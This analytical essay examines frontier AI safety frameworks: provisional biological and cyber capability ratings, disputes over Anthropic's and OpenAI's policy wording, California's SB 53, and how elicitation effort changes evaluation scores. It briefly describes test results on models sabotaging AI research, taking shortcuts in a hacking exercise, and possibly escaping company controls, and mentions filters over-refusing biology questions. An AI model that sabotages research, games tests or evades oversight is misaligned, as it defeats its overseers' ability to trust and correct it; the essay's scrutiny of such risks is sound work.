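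Eight outside testers from SecureBio used a version of the model that did not refuse requests. They judged it roughly equal to o3, except that it was better at tasks that required finding and combining many sources. On ten hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which exaggerates the difference. The testers thought the improved ability to find and combine sources would be particularly useful to a malicious actor.

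Seven other experts, whom OpenAI had invited to spend three to five hours with the system, saw substantial potential for uplift, particularly for graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They thought inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and that the system's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. The High threshold concerns novices, so their finding is about a somewhat different group, although the experts also worried about a resourceful, persistent novice.

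In August, OpenAI also treated GPT-5 as High, but wrote that the main purpose was "organizational readiness" for later updates that might be more capable. It described GPT-5 itself as still "on the cusp". SecureBio found the model broadly similar to o3, which OpenAI had released without a High rating four months earlier. The change therefore reflected OpenAI's expectations of future models more than new findings about GPT-5. Anthropic had similar motives for preparing ASL-3 early.

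Readers who see only the label can easily miss this uncertainty. Fortune (2025) reported that the High classification meant ChatGPT agent could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, but OpenAI had said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could do this.

### Objections to provisional ratings

One objection is that "we cannot rule it out" does not specify what result would settle the matter, so a provisional rating can last indefinitely. Anthropic promised to keep evaluating Opus 4 and said it might remove the protections, but it did not say what finding would lead it to do so. Its existing tests were unlikely to produce such a finding, because a later version of Opus 4 was not going to become worse at biology and the upper line of the uplift trial may have been unreachable. Ho and Berg thought answering the most sceptical experts would probably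 require trials of physical laboratory work, which are expensive.

OpenAI came closer to stating a criterion for GPT-5 than it had for o3. It built a new test of 156 questions about problems in unpublished laboratory procedures, and used the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold. But OpenAI's stated reason for the rating was to be ready for future models, and that reason would apply whatever GPT-5 scored on the test.

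Another objection is that a provisional rating lets a developer avoid admitting that a model has crossed a line. The protections are the same either way, but an admission would raise questions about models the developer had already released. If OpenAI had found that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help novices, it would have had to explain why o3, with similar scores, could not. There is no evidence that either company chose its wording for this reason, and both may have been describing their uncertainty accurately, but outsiders cannot tell from the wording alone.

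The opposite worry is that protections will spread without evidence that anyone needs them. Anthropic wrote that the possibility of AI helping people make and use these weapons was "not yet empirically established". Filters also interfere with legitimate work. When Anthropic retrained an experimental filter to resist new attacks, the share of harmless material it blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on test sets that included one of graduate-level biology questions. Anthropic expected the filters it deployed to affect only a narrow range of traffic. But a year later, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions triggered a switch from Anthropic's newest model to an older one.

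### The reply that precaution is the purpose

Defenders of these upgrades answer that a safety framework exists so that developers act before they have proof, which might come only after an attack. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Perrigo in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* (*Time*, 2025) that Opus 4 was "close enough that we can't rule it out", though the company was not claiming to know that the model was risky. NTI's *Risky Business*, from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for rating ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence and called such precaution essential.

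The earlier calculation supports these upgrades. If Heron has a 28% chance of being dangerous, protections are worth having whenever the harm they would prevent in a dangerous model is more than about 3.5 times their cost (1 / 0.28). The harm from a weapon that could start a pandemic would easily exceed that. About seven in ten upgrades made on this basis would turn out to be unnecessary, but developers would miss fewer real dangers.

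Ho and Berg did not think that existing evaluations provided strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They still concluded that Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3, because the evidence made the danger plausible and could not rule it out.

Precaution is a good answer to the complaint about missing proof, but a much weaker one to the complaint about missing criteria, because a developer can act early and still say what would change its mind. To be consistent, a developer must also treat similar models alike. If uncertainty was enough reason to add safeguards to GPT-5, it was presumably enough reason to add them to o3.

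The reply also depends on the protections being in operation. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported Anthropic's disclosure that its blocking filters had not covered the platforms it uses to collect human feedback on its models. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed the ASL-3 safeguards, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access during that time. Anthropic therefore carried out the Opus 4 upgrade less completely than outsiders had reason to believe.

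### Later ratings

Anthropic had neither confirmed nor withdrawn the rating by September 2025. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) still called the upgrade precautionary and applied it only to the Opus 4 family. By then the company was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study, after an eight-person pilot found no uplift.

In 2026 Anthropic used firmer language about newer models. It wrote that it would "treat" Claude Mythos 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, and it judged that Mythos 5.1 actually had this capability. That judgment does not show that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold a year earlier, because Mythos 5.1 was far more capable and Anthropic had also changed its definitions, as Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

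In 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the next threshold, for novel weapons, but admitted that this was a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. In 2025, doubt had been enough for Anthropic to treat Opus 4 as if it had crossed the earlier threshold. The decisions are not strictly comparable, because the newer threshold is more demanding and Anthropic had changed its policy in between, but outsiders can no longer assume that an uncertain result will lead to a higher rating.

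OpenAI's wording changed less. It was still "treating" GPT-5.5 Instant, a much later model, as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI settled its doubts about Astra within weeks, but experts could watch that model break into real software. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test for a biological weapon.

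## Disputes over what the policy's wording requires

A critic can accept a developer's rating of a model and still ask whether the developer did what its own policy requires at that rating.

### The promise to define ASL-4

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". It released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025. The journalist Garrison Lovely reported in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company had reached ASL-3 without publicly defining ASL-4, even though it claimed to have ruled out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4 protections.

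A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision that changed what the levels meant. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Anthropic staff also argued publicly that the policy had ASL-4 thresholds for weapons and for automated research, and that the company had tested Opus 4 against both.

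Who is right depends on what it means to define ASL-4. In the 2023 policy, a safety level described both a kind of model and a set of safeguards. Since October 2024, Anthropic had defined the term as safeguards only. The thresholds specified when a model would need ASL-4 protections, which was enough for Anthropic to test whether Opus 4 needed them. But the thresholds didn't describe the protections themselves, so Anthropic had not defined ASL-4 in the newer sense. Anthropic did not always keep to that sense, and in a later report on Opus 4 it wrote of an "ASL-4 AI R&D threshold" (Anthropic, 2025). Lovely also pointed out that the 2023 promise had covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model getting close to ASL-4, and that the May 2025 policy did not include these.

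Anthropic had announced that it was dropping the promise in the changelog for the policy's 31 March 2025 version, where few people would look. It wrote that it had "decided not to maintain a commitment" to define the next level's evaluations in advance, because capability thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The summary on Anthropic's website mentioned the new promise but not that the old one had been dropped. Lovely later updated the article to say that a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from the same page, did discuss the change. The word "quietly" therefore seems fair, although Anthropic did not conceal the change.

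Anthropic dropped the promise less than two months before it fell due. The spokesperson disputed that the company could change its policy at any time, saying the board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company accountable. That process still allows the company to withdraw a promise shortly before it falls due, if the board approves.

The lost promise had some value to outsiders, because a company that fixes its tests in advance cannot choose them after seeing how the model performs. Anthropic had already moved away from fixed tests in October 2024, saying that they might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed frequently. These are good reasons, but the change meant that readers had to rely on Anthropic's judgement that Opus 4 was below the next level more than the 2023 policy had led them to expect.

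### GPT-5.3-Codex and long-range autonomy

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and for the first time treated a model as High in cybersecurity. This was another precautionary upgrade. OpenAI used three cybersecurity tests and considered success on all three necessary, but not sufficient, for High capability (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to succeed on all three. In simulated networks, it completed 80% of the attack scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, described it as the first that "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026).

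The rating raised the question of what OpenAI had to do when it used the model internally. Its framework provides for safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. Skill at hacking makes such behaviour more dangerous because the model might get past the company's controls or copy itself elsewhere. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had deployed GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the allegation and the company's reply.

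OpenAI hardly disputed the facts, but argued that it did not need a formal report on safeguards for internal deployment. It had been monitoring its internal use of Codex models for five months, though only after the event, so the monitoring could not stop a harmful action. OpenAI conceded in the system card that this would not be adequate for such a report. It wrote that the safeguards are necessary only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It called its framework's wording "ambiguous", acknowledged that readers could think the safeguards applied regardless of autonomy, and promised to clarify it in future versions.

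Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and replied that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". According to Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, came to the same view. The group also argued that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

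That last argument is hard to answer. Outsiders can only hold a company to what it wrote, and OpenAI announced the narrower meaning in the same document as the first model to benefit from it, though it may well have intended that meaning all along. Anthropic has had a milder version of this problem. In 2024, it disclosed that it had replaced an autonomy test named in its policy, although one could read the policy as requiring an amendment first. It said it would clarify ambiguities proactively in future.

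OpenAI's narrower reading of the requirement is reasonable as a matter of safety, because a model that is good at hacking but loses track of its task after an hour is unlikely to carry out a long campaign of sabotage. But this reading makes sense only if the company can tell whether a model has long-range autonomy.

OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex did. It also wrote that it lacked robust tests and cut-offs for this ability and had to rely on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests how well a model carries out tasks through a computer's command line. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company's internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the proxy results.

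Other results in the system card are mixed. OpenAI interpreted the model's success in the simulated networks as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one scenario, the model had to find by trial and error which unreliable connections it could use to control a computer, and it was the first model OpenAI had seen do this reliably. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making new discoveries after tens of hours of analysis. But Irregular, a security company, often had to restart the model because it gave up or asked for hints against instructions. The model also solved none of the challenges in Irregular's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. On OpenAI's tests of internal engineering work, it did about as well as its predecessors or slightly worse.

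Apollo Research measured the model's ability to sabotage AI research and gave it an average best score of 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.66 for the previous Codex model and above the scores of human practitioners. Apollo warned that this might weaken safety arguments based on what a model is unable to do. The tasks were short, though, and the testers had told the model to commit sabotage, so the result is weak evidence of whether it could keep up a deception for weeks.

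These results could fit a model above or below the threshold, because nobody had specified where it lay. "Extended periods" could mean hours or months. A usable test would also have to specify how often the model must succeed and how much human help it may receive. Tasks that last for days are slow to run and hard to grade, which may be why OpenAI was still using shorter substitutes. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not definitively show that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks of autonomous work. This is a fair criticism of OpenAI's confidence, but a high benchmark rank doesn't establish long-range autonomy either.

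OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to the two conditions. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had not found evidence of it. If it had been equally cautious about both, it would probably have needed the safeguards even on its own reading. OpenAI could reply that autonomy is not one of its three areas with thresholds, so its usual caution does not apply. But the safeguards depend on both conditions, so being strict about one achieves little if the company is lenient about the other.

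The Midas Project therefore had a good case that OpenAI had not done what its framework, as written, required. Its case that the model was dangerous was much weaker, because Apollo found low rates of covert deception and OpenAI's monitoring, though limited, suggested the same.

A numerical threshold would have prevented the argument about autonomy, but people can agree on a threshold and a model's score and still disagree about whether the threshold applies to that model. In August 2025, xAI published a policy against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

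### SB 53 and the legal weight of wording

Before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a company that broke its own safety policy risked little more than its reputation. The law requires major AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and it prohibits misleading statements about compliance. According to Nolan, the frameworks must address catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Gallagher gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation.

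The law leaves most of a framework's content to the developer. To decide whether OpenAI broke it, a regulator or court would have to interpret OpenAI's own text, and might have to choose between its ordinary meaning and the one the company says it intended. Another question is whether OpenAI made a misleading statement. It wrote in the system card's introduction that the High rating meant "activating the associated safeguards", but explained only much later in the document why it thought the misalignment safeguards were not among them.

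OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The California attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but it would not confirm or deny any investigation and gave no view on how to read the disputed passage. In July, after an OpenAI model broke into another company's systems, Fortune (2026) reported renewed doubts about whether OpenAI had properly implemented the safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment".

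Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A company can adopt almost any plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. However, this also gives companies a reason to write less precise plans, because it is easier to prove that a company broke a precise promise than a vague one.

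Anthropic meets SB 53's requirements through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers that carry no binding protections. This assessment is not neutral, because The Midas Project was a party to the dispute with OpenAI and campaigns for stronger rules. Anthropic confirms in a footnote to the scaling policy that it handles the law's specific definitions in separate documents. If Anthropic dropped a promise like the one about ASL-4 today, it would be changing a policy it treats as voluntary, and critics would find it harder to turn their complaint into a legal one.

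The policy analyst Dean Ball has defended the law's flexibility, arguing that AI changes too quickly for legislators to specify good standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators probably should not write the technical rules, and would prefer that an independent body write them. This would remove at least one problem in the OpenAI dispute, where OpenAI had to follow the rule and was also the authority on what it meant.

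### Anthropic's rewritten thresholds

A developer can also change its policy's wording before a dispute arises. Anthropic issued five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and July 2026, and four of them changed the wording of a threshold for automated research or novel weapons.

On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the older automated-research threshold, but added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold as part of a complete rewrite of the policy.

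| Version | Automated research | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 (the older scheme) | Two levels: fully automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically accelerating the growth of AI systems | Substantially improving a moderately resourced state programme's ability to develop weapons |
| February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Significantly helping, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19 |
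| April 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or automation doubles the pace of AI progress | No change |
| May 2026 | No change | Substituting for scarce experts in developing a weapon with effects comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19 |
| July 2026 | As in April, but the overall pace must actually double; offsetting a slowdown does not count | No change |

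Anthropic rewrote the policy in February partly because it believed that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company had also found that specifying a fixed list of safeguards for future models was too rigid.

Anthropic revised the policy in April in response to readers who had noticed that "two years of progress" could refer either to AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity. It chose capabilities, the more demanding reading. Anthropic described the revision as minor on its website but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this threshold in the policy's changelog. The changelog description is more accurate, since the February version had no test based on replacing the company's researchers.

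The July revision also addressed the case where AI tools only offset a slowdown in progress. For example, AI systems might normally improve ninefold in a year, but progress without AI tools would have slowed to threefold. At that slower rate, a ninefold improvement would take two years, so tools that restore the original rate double the pace. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the automated-research threshold, because overall progress would be no faster than before. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and a steady pace might just continue as it is. This position is coherent, but it means that automation could become very important to AI research without any model crossing the threshold.

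The new wording for novel weapons is harder to compare with the old. It raises the threshold by requiring a model that substitutes for a scarce expert rather than one that "significantly helps", but lowers it by including weapons with effects comparable to those of COVID-19, when previously the effects had to be far worse. Anthropic said it revised the wording to "better track the threat model of concern". Mowshowitz thought replacing experts was a reasonable main scenario, but worried that Anthropic would overlook other ways a model could help.

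These changes affected how to read the conclusions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. According to The Next Web, the company reported that its models may provide significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but do not meet the new weapons threshold. Significant uplift sounds much like "significantly help," the wording used in February. The models might still have been below the February threshold because it required greater damage, but the new determination doesn't establish whether they were.

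On automated research, Anthropic reported that its own work was significantly faster than before but not yet twice as fast, and that its clearest tests had saturated. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company also saw signs that its models were accelerating research. A reader who saw only that Anthropic's models had stayed below the automated-research threshold in both February and August could easily miss this change. The two findings use different definitions, so comparing them doesn't reveal whether the models had moved closer to danger. Anthropic could make them comparable by judging its models against both the old and the new wording in the first report after each revision.

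Revisions to the threshold's wording can also change when Anthropic must obtain outside review. A model that crosses the automated-research threshold counts as "highly capable", and Anthropic must obtain an independent review of any risk report from which it has removed important information. GovAI describes this as a very high bar.

None of this shows that Anthropic rewrote a threshold to avoid crossing it. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think this pressure had led the company to make unreasonable decisions. The 2026 policy should reduce that pressure, because crossing a threshold no longer commits Anthropic to a pause. Anthropic may therefore be more candid in its determinations, though they now have less effect on what the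 company does.

Mowshowitz no longer takes such thresholds literally. If a leading developer's model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the developer to change the threshold or find another way around it. He also expects the developer to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made mostly good release decisions, and he accepts that they must sometimes relax their rules. But he wants them to require much stronger reasons for relaxing a rule when a model is about to cross a threshold, and to honor some thresholds even when that seems pointless.

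## Repeating the developer's tests with more effort

An outsider with access to the model can check the developer's scores by running the same test with better tools, more attempts or more time. This matters most when a developer cites a low score as evidence that its model is safe, because a capable model can also score low if the test is run with too little effort.

### What a tester can change

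The prompt is the easiest thing to change, and the effect is often small. Chan (2024), in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, when OpenAI had it reason step by step, and 87.2% when it didn't. The same technique often made Google's older PaLM model worse, so testers can't assume that it helps every model.

Tools and scaffolding can matter far more. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it run commands, see the results and try again. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing the results of scientific papers, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the benchmark's standard scaffold and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The older Opus 4.1 did better with the standard scaffold. An evaluator who uses one scaffold for every model may therefore badly underrate some of them, even though this seems the fairest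 way to compare them.

Refusals lower a model's score but don't show whether it could have answered correctly. If the hypothetical model Heron refuses 60% of the questions on a biology test and gets 70% of the rest right, its raw score is 28% (0.4 × 0.7). SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two of its biology tests, but did better than almost every other model on the questions they answered. The refused questions may have been harder, so scores on the answered questions may overstate the models' ability. The best solution is to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse, which developers have and outsiders usually don't.

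Fine-tuning, or extra training on a narrow set of tasks, is the most thorough method and usually the most expensive. A developer can use it to remove refusals and to make the model as good as possible at the dangerous task. The resulting score indicates what someone with full control of the model could get it to do, which may be far more than an ordinary customer could.

### Meta's hacking tests

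In 2024, Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests that includes exercises in exploiting memory-handling flaws in programs. Meta ran them on several companies' models, found low scores and concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states". Developers use the same kind of reasoning when they decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, though Meta was not making that decision here.

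Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought Meta had made the exercises unrealistically difficult. Each model received a program's source code and had to reply with an input that would break it, without first writing out any reasoning or trying the input. Glazunov and Brand built a scaffold called Naptime, which let models write out their reasoning and gave them a code browser, a debugger, a way to run Python scripts and an automatic check on whether the attack had worked.

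With Naptime, the top score on the buffer overflow tests, where the model has to exploit a program that writes past the end of its allotted memory, rose from 0.05 to 1.00. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, though readers of *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* could easily assume it was Meta's, because Stein-Perlman cites the case there as an example of Meta's poor elicitation. Glazunov and Brand also repeated Meta's original method, so readers can separate the effect of the scaffold from the effect of extra attempts.

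| GPT-4 Turbo's score | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, Meta's prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Buffer overflow, Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption, Meta's prompt with better crash detection | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Memory corruption, Naptime | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Memory corruption, Naptime, after removing a shortcut | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

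On the buffer overflow tests, most of the improvement came from the scaffold. A single attempt with Naptime scored 0.71, while 20 attempts with Meta's prompt scored only 0.20. Meta's prompt also did not mention that the model needed to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence explaining this, the score of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

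The last row of the table shows that a higher score is not always a better measurement. Some of the memory corruption exercises had an unintended easy solution, and GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55 once the researchers removed it. Similarly, Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved one hacking exercise by searching the computer for the hidden text instead of attacking the program. A capable model with good tools will find more such shortcuts, so someone has to read through what it did.

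Glazunov and Brand did not conclude that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous. They thought models needed substantial progress before they could make much difference to the daily work of security researchers, who first have to work out where in a large system to look. Stein-Perlman also accepted that the model was not dangerous but called Meta's reasoning "totally wrong". Meta's conclusion may well have been true, but its tests could not support it, because a model much better at hacking might also have failed them. Meta listed the missing tools as a limitation in the next version of its tests but kept the same method.

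### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A model that solves a task 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts, because the chance of failing all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

Anthropic previously planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, because such a model "can likely be easily improved to achieve a much higher success rate". Stein-Perlman agreed with this reasoning and complained that Anthropic and OpenAI later gave their models only one attempt at AI research tasks.

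How much repeated attempts matter depends on the cut-off. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet includes a task in which the model has to remove near-duplicate entries from a file. Anthropic set the cut-off at success in 20% of trials, and the model succeeded in 4 of 30, or 13%. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 76% at the model's rate and 89% at the cut-off rate, so the model remains below the cut-off. A low cut-off for single attempts already allows for a user trying again.

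The complaint is much stronger for Anthropic's test of harder software engineering tasks. The cut-off was an average success rate of 50%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 23% on 42 tasks. If the model had a 23% chance on every task, it would solve about 93% of them at least once in ten attempts. But if it always solved the same ten or so tasks and never the others, extra attempts would not increase the number it solved.

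Extra attempts usually raise a model's score, but by less than they would if each attempt were independent, because a model that misunderstands a problem tends to misunderstand it every time. On the memory corruption tests, for example, GPT-4 Turbo solved 32% of the exercises in one attempt with Meta's prompt and better crash detection, and 40% in ten attempts. If it had had the same chance on every exercise and each attempt had been independent, ten attempts would have solved 98%. Testers therefore need to run the extra attempts, since they can't calculate the result from the average success rate.

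Counting the best attempt is fair if a real user could tell which attempt was best and could tolerate the failures. Someone looking for a flaw in a program on their own computer can do both, because the program either crashes or doesn't. An attacker on a live network, however, may alert the defenders with the first failed attempt. A novice trying to make a biological weapon would be even worse off, since they couldn't tell which of ten laboratory procedures was right and would need weeks to try each one.

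Picking the highest score also exaggerates ability when the scores are noisy, as *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) notes in its survey of tests of AI research. Suppose a model produces ten equally good programs, each with a true score of 0.5, and each measurement is typically off by 0.1. The best of the ten will score about 0.65 on average, by luck. Measuring the chosen program again corrects for this. If the model is compared with people, they should also get the same number of attempts.

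### Two disputed scores on RE-Bench

RE-Bench is a set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks from METR, each of which takes a human expert several hours. A score of 0 means the model has not improved on the solution it started with, and a score of 1 means it has matched a good solution written by an expert.

Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on modified versions of four tasks, such as writing fast code for a graphics chip and repairing a damaged language model. The model averaged 0.24. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic's score for the previous model, the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was 0.21, but METR had earlier got 0.51 from that model on the same four tasks. The two testers' scores for the older model therefore differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models, a difference Anthropic described as within the noise.

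Anthropic had warned in the system card that infrastructure differences made its scores "not directly comparable" with METR's, and said it aimed to reduce those differences. Stein-Perlman assumed that Anthropic's elicitation was worse. He allowed that there might be a good reason, but thought the company should explain it.

Another possible reason is that METR and Anthropic summarised the attempts differently. A similar difference affected Google's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stein-Perlman reports that Google originally gave the model a score of about 0.15. The May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives 0.73 and says the result was recalculated "using METR's methodology". Stein-Perlman, who gives the new score as about 0.72, describes the change as giving the model multiple attempts. Google used five of the seven tasks because the other two needed internet access.

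The score rose almost fivefold, apparently without any change to the model. If METR's 0.51 also reflected the best of several attempts while Anthropic's 0.21 was an average over all of them, much of that gap could come from how attempts were counted rather than how hard each tester tried. The published figures don't show whether this is the case. They do support Anthropic's warning that scores from different set-ups are not comparable, but a company that gives this warning should also say which differences matter, because otherwise readers cannot use either score.

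Google did not change its determination after the recalculation. The updated card still states that Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved roughly 10–30% of expert performance on average, although its best attempts sometimes matched or beat the expert-written solution. One of Google's two thresholds for AI research requires the model to automate the whole research process at a competitive cost, and a score of 0.73 on five short tasks is very far from that.

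The other threshold is a substantial acceleration of AI progress, for example a doubling. Google judged that the model had "likely" not reached it, citing poor median performance. This argument is weaker because the median is the wrong measure. A researcher who asks for ten solutions will use the best one, and it is easy to tell which piece of code runs fastest. Google had no dedicated test for this threshold at the time, but I would not expect a better test to give a different answer for a model from early 2025.

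The gap probably did not affect Anthropic's determination either. Even 0.51 is well short of expert level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also missed the cut-offs on the software engineering and file-cleaning tests. But Anthropic did not say what RE-Bench score would have worried it.

Newer models have made these scores obsolete. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which draws on METR's published records, lists success rates of 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates count passes and failures, so they aren't comparable with the older averages, but the test is now close to saturated.

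### Larger inference budgets

A model's inference budget is the amount of computation it may use while working on a task. A tester can raise the budget by allowing longer reasoning or more steps. When Glazunov and Brand raised the limit from 16 steps to 32, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on the original memory corruption tests rose from 0.60 to 0.76.

Findings from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the benefit of extra time depends a good deal on the task. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet different amounts of time to think about four sets of biology questions, and more thinking improved its score on only one, ProtocolQA. The experts who graded its answers about biological weapons found that thinking often did not seem to help. In contrast, GPT-5.3-Codex kept making new discoveries over tens of hours in the US government's security tests. A plausible explanation is that extra time helps most when a model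 can try something and see whether it worked, and that thinking longer will rarely supply a fact the model lacks.

If a score is still rising at the largest budget the developer tried, the reported figure understates what an attacker with a larger budget could achieve. A developer can show whether this is the case by plotting the score against the budget. A flattened curve is some evidence that more computation would not help, although a better scaffold still might. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) notes that nobody can prove an elicitation method could not be improved. Since a critic can therefore always ask for more effort, it is more useful to ask whether the effort matches what the people in the threat model could manage.

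### The promise to test fine-tuned models

In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler wrote that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions of its models specially trained for a dangerous task, such as designing new biological weapons. He praised the commitment, which was part of OpenAI's original framework, but found it "not clear" from public reports that the company was following through.

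This was a complaint about missing evidence. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had used "custom fine-tuning" when testing GPT-4o, but this brief description doesn't establish that it trained the model for particular dangerous tasks. One reader objected that a model's most capable version never exists at release, because people later build better scaffolds for it. That is true, but another comment pointed out that companies sometimes already have specialised versions internally and don't seem to test those either.

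When OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported Adler's criticism that the new version no longer required tests of fine-tuned models and that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". In a comment quoted by CyberScoop, Adler accepted that people could disagree about whether such tests were necessary. He thought it better to remove a commitment than to keep it and not follow it, but he wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had backed off.

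Four months later, OpenAI ran this kind of test on gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights it was about to publish. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can retrain it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They tried to make the model as dangerous as possible by training one version on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and another on capture-the-flag hacking exercises. Both versions did worse than o3. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High capability in either area, even after this training.

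The study is a serious attempt at the testing Adler had asked for, but on a model for which the need was most obvious. The case for testing fine-tuned versions is weaker when a model stays on OpenAI's servers, because customers cannot freely retrain it, though someone who stole the weights could. The study also shows that such tests are practical for closed models, since an early draft reported results from applying the same method to o4-mini, whose weights OpenAI had not released.

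METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, which had to be feasible within 14 business days. OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR was particularly interested in ProtocolQA, which it considered the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. It suggested training the model on material more like that test, and OpenAI added laboratory procedures into which o3 had deliberately introduced errors. METR also asked for data separating refusals from real failures, and for plots of scores against inference budgets in both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI published several graphs for a version trained only not to refuse, but plotted scores against inference budget for only one test.

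OpenAI's threat model concerned people with limited resources, so METR's review did not consider, for example, a biology company that retrained the model extensively and then published the result for others to build on.

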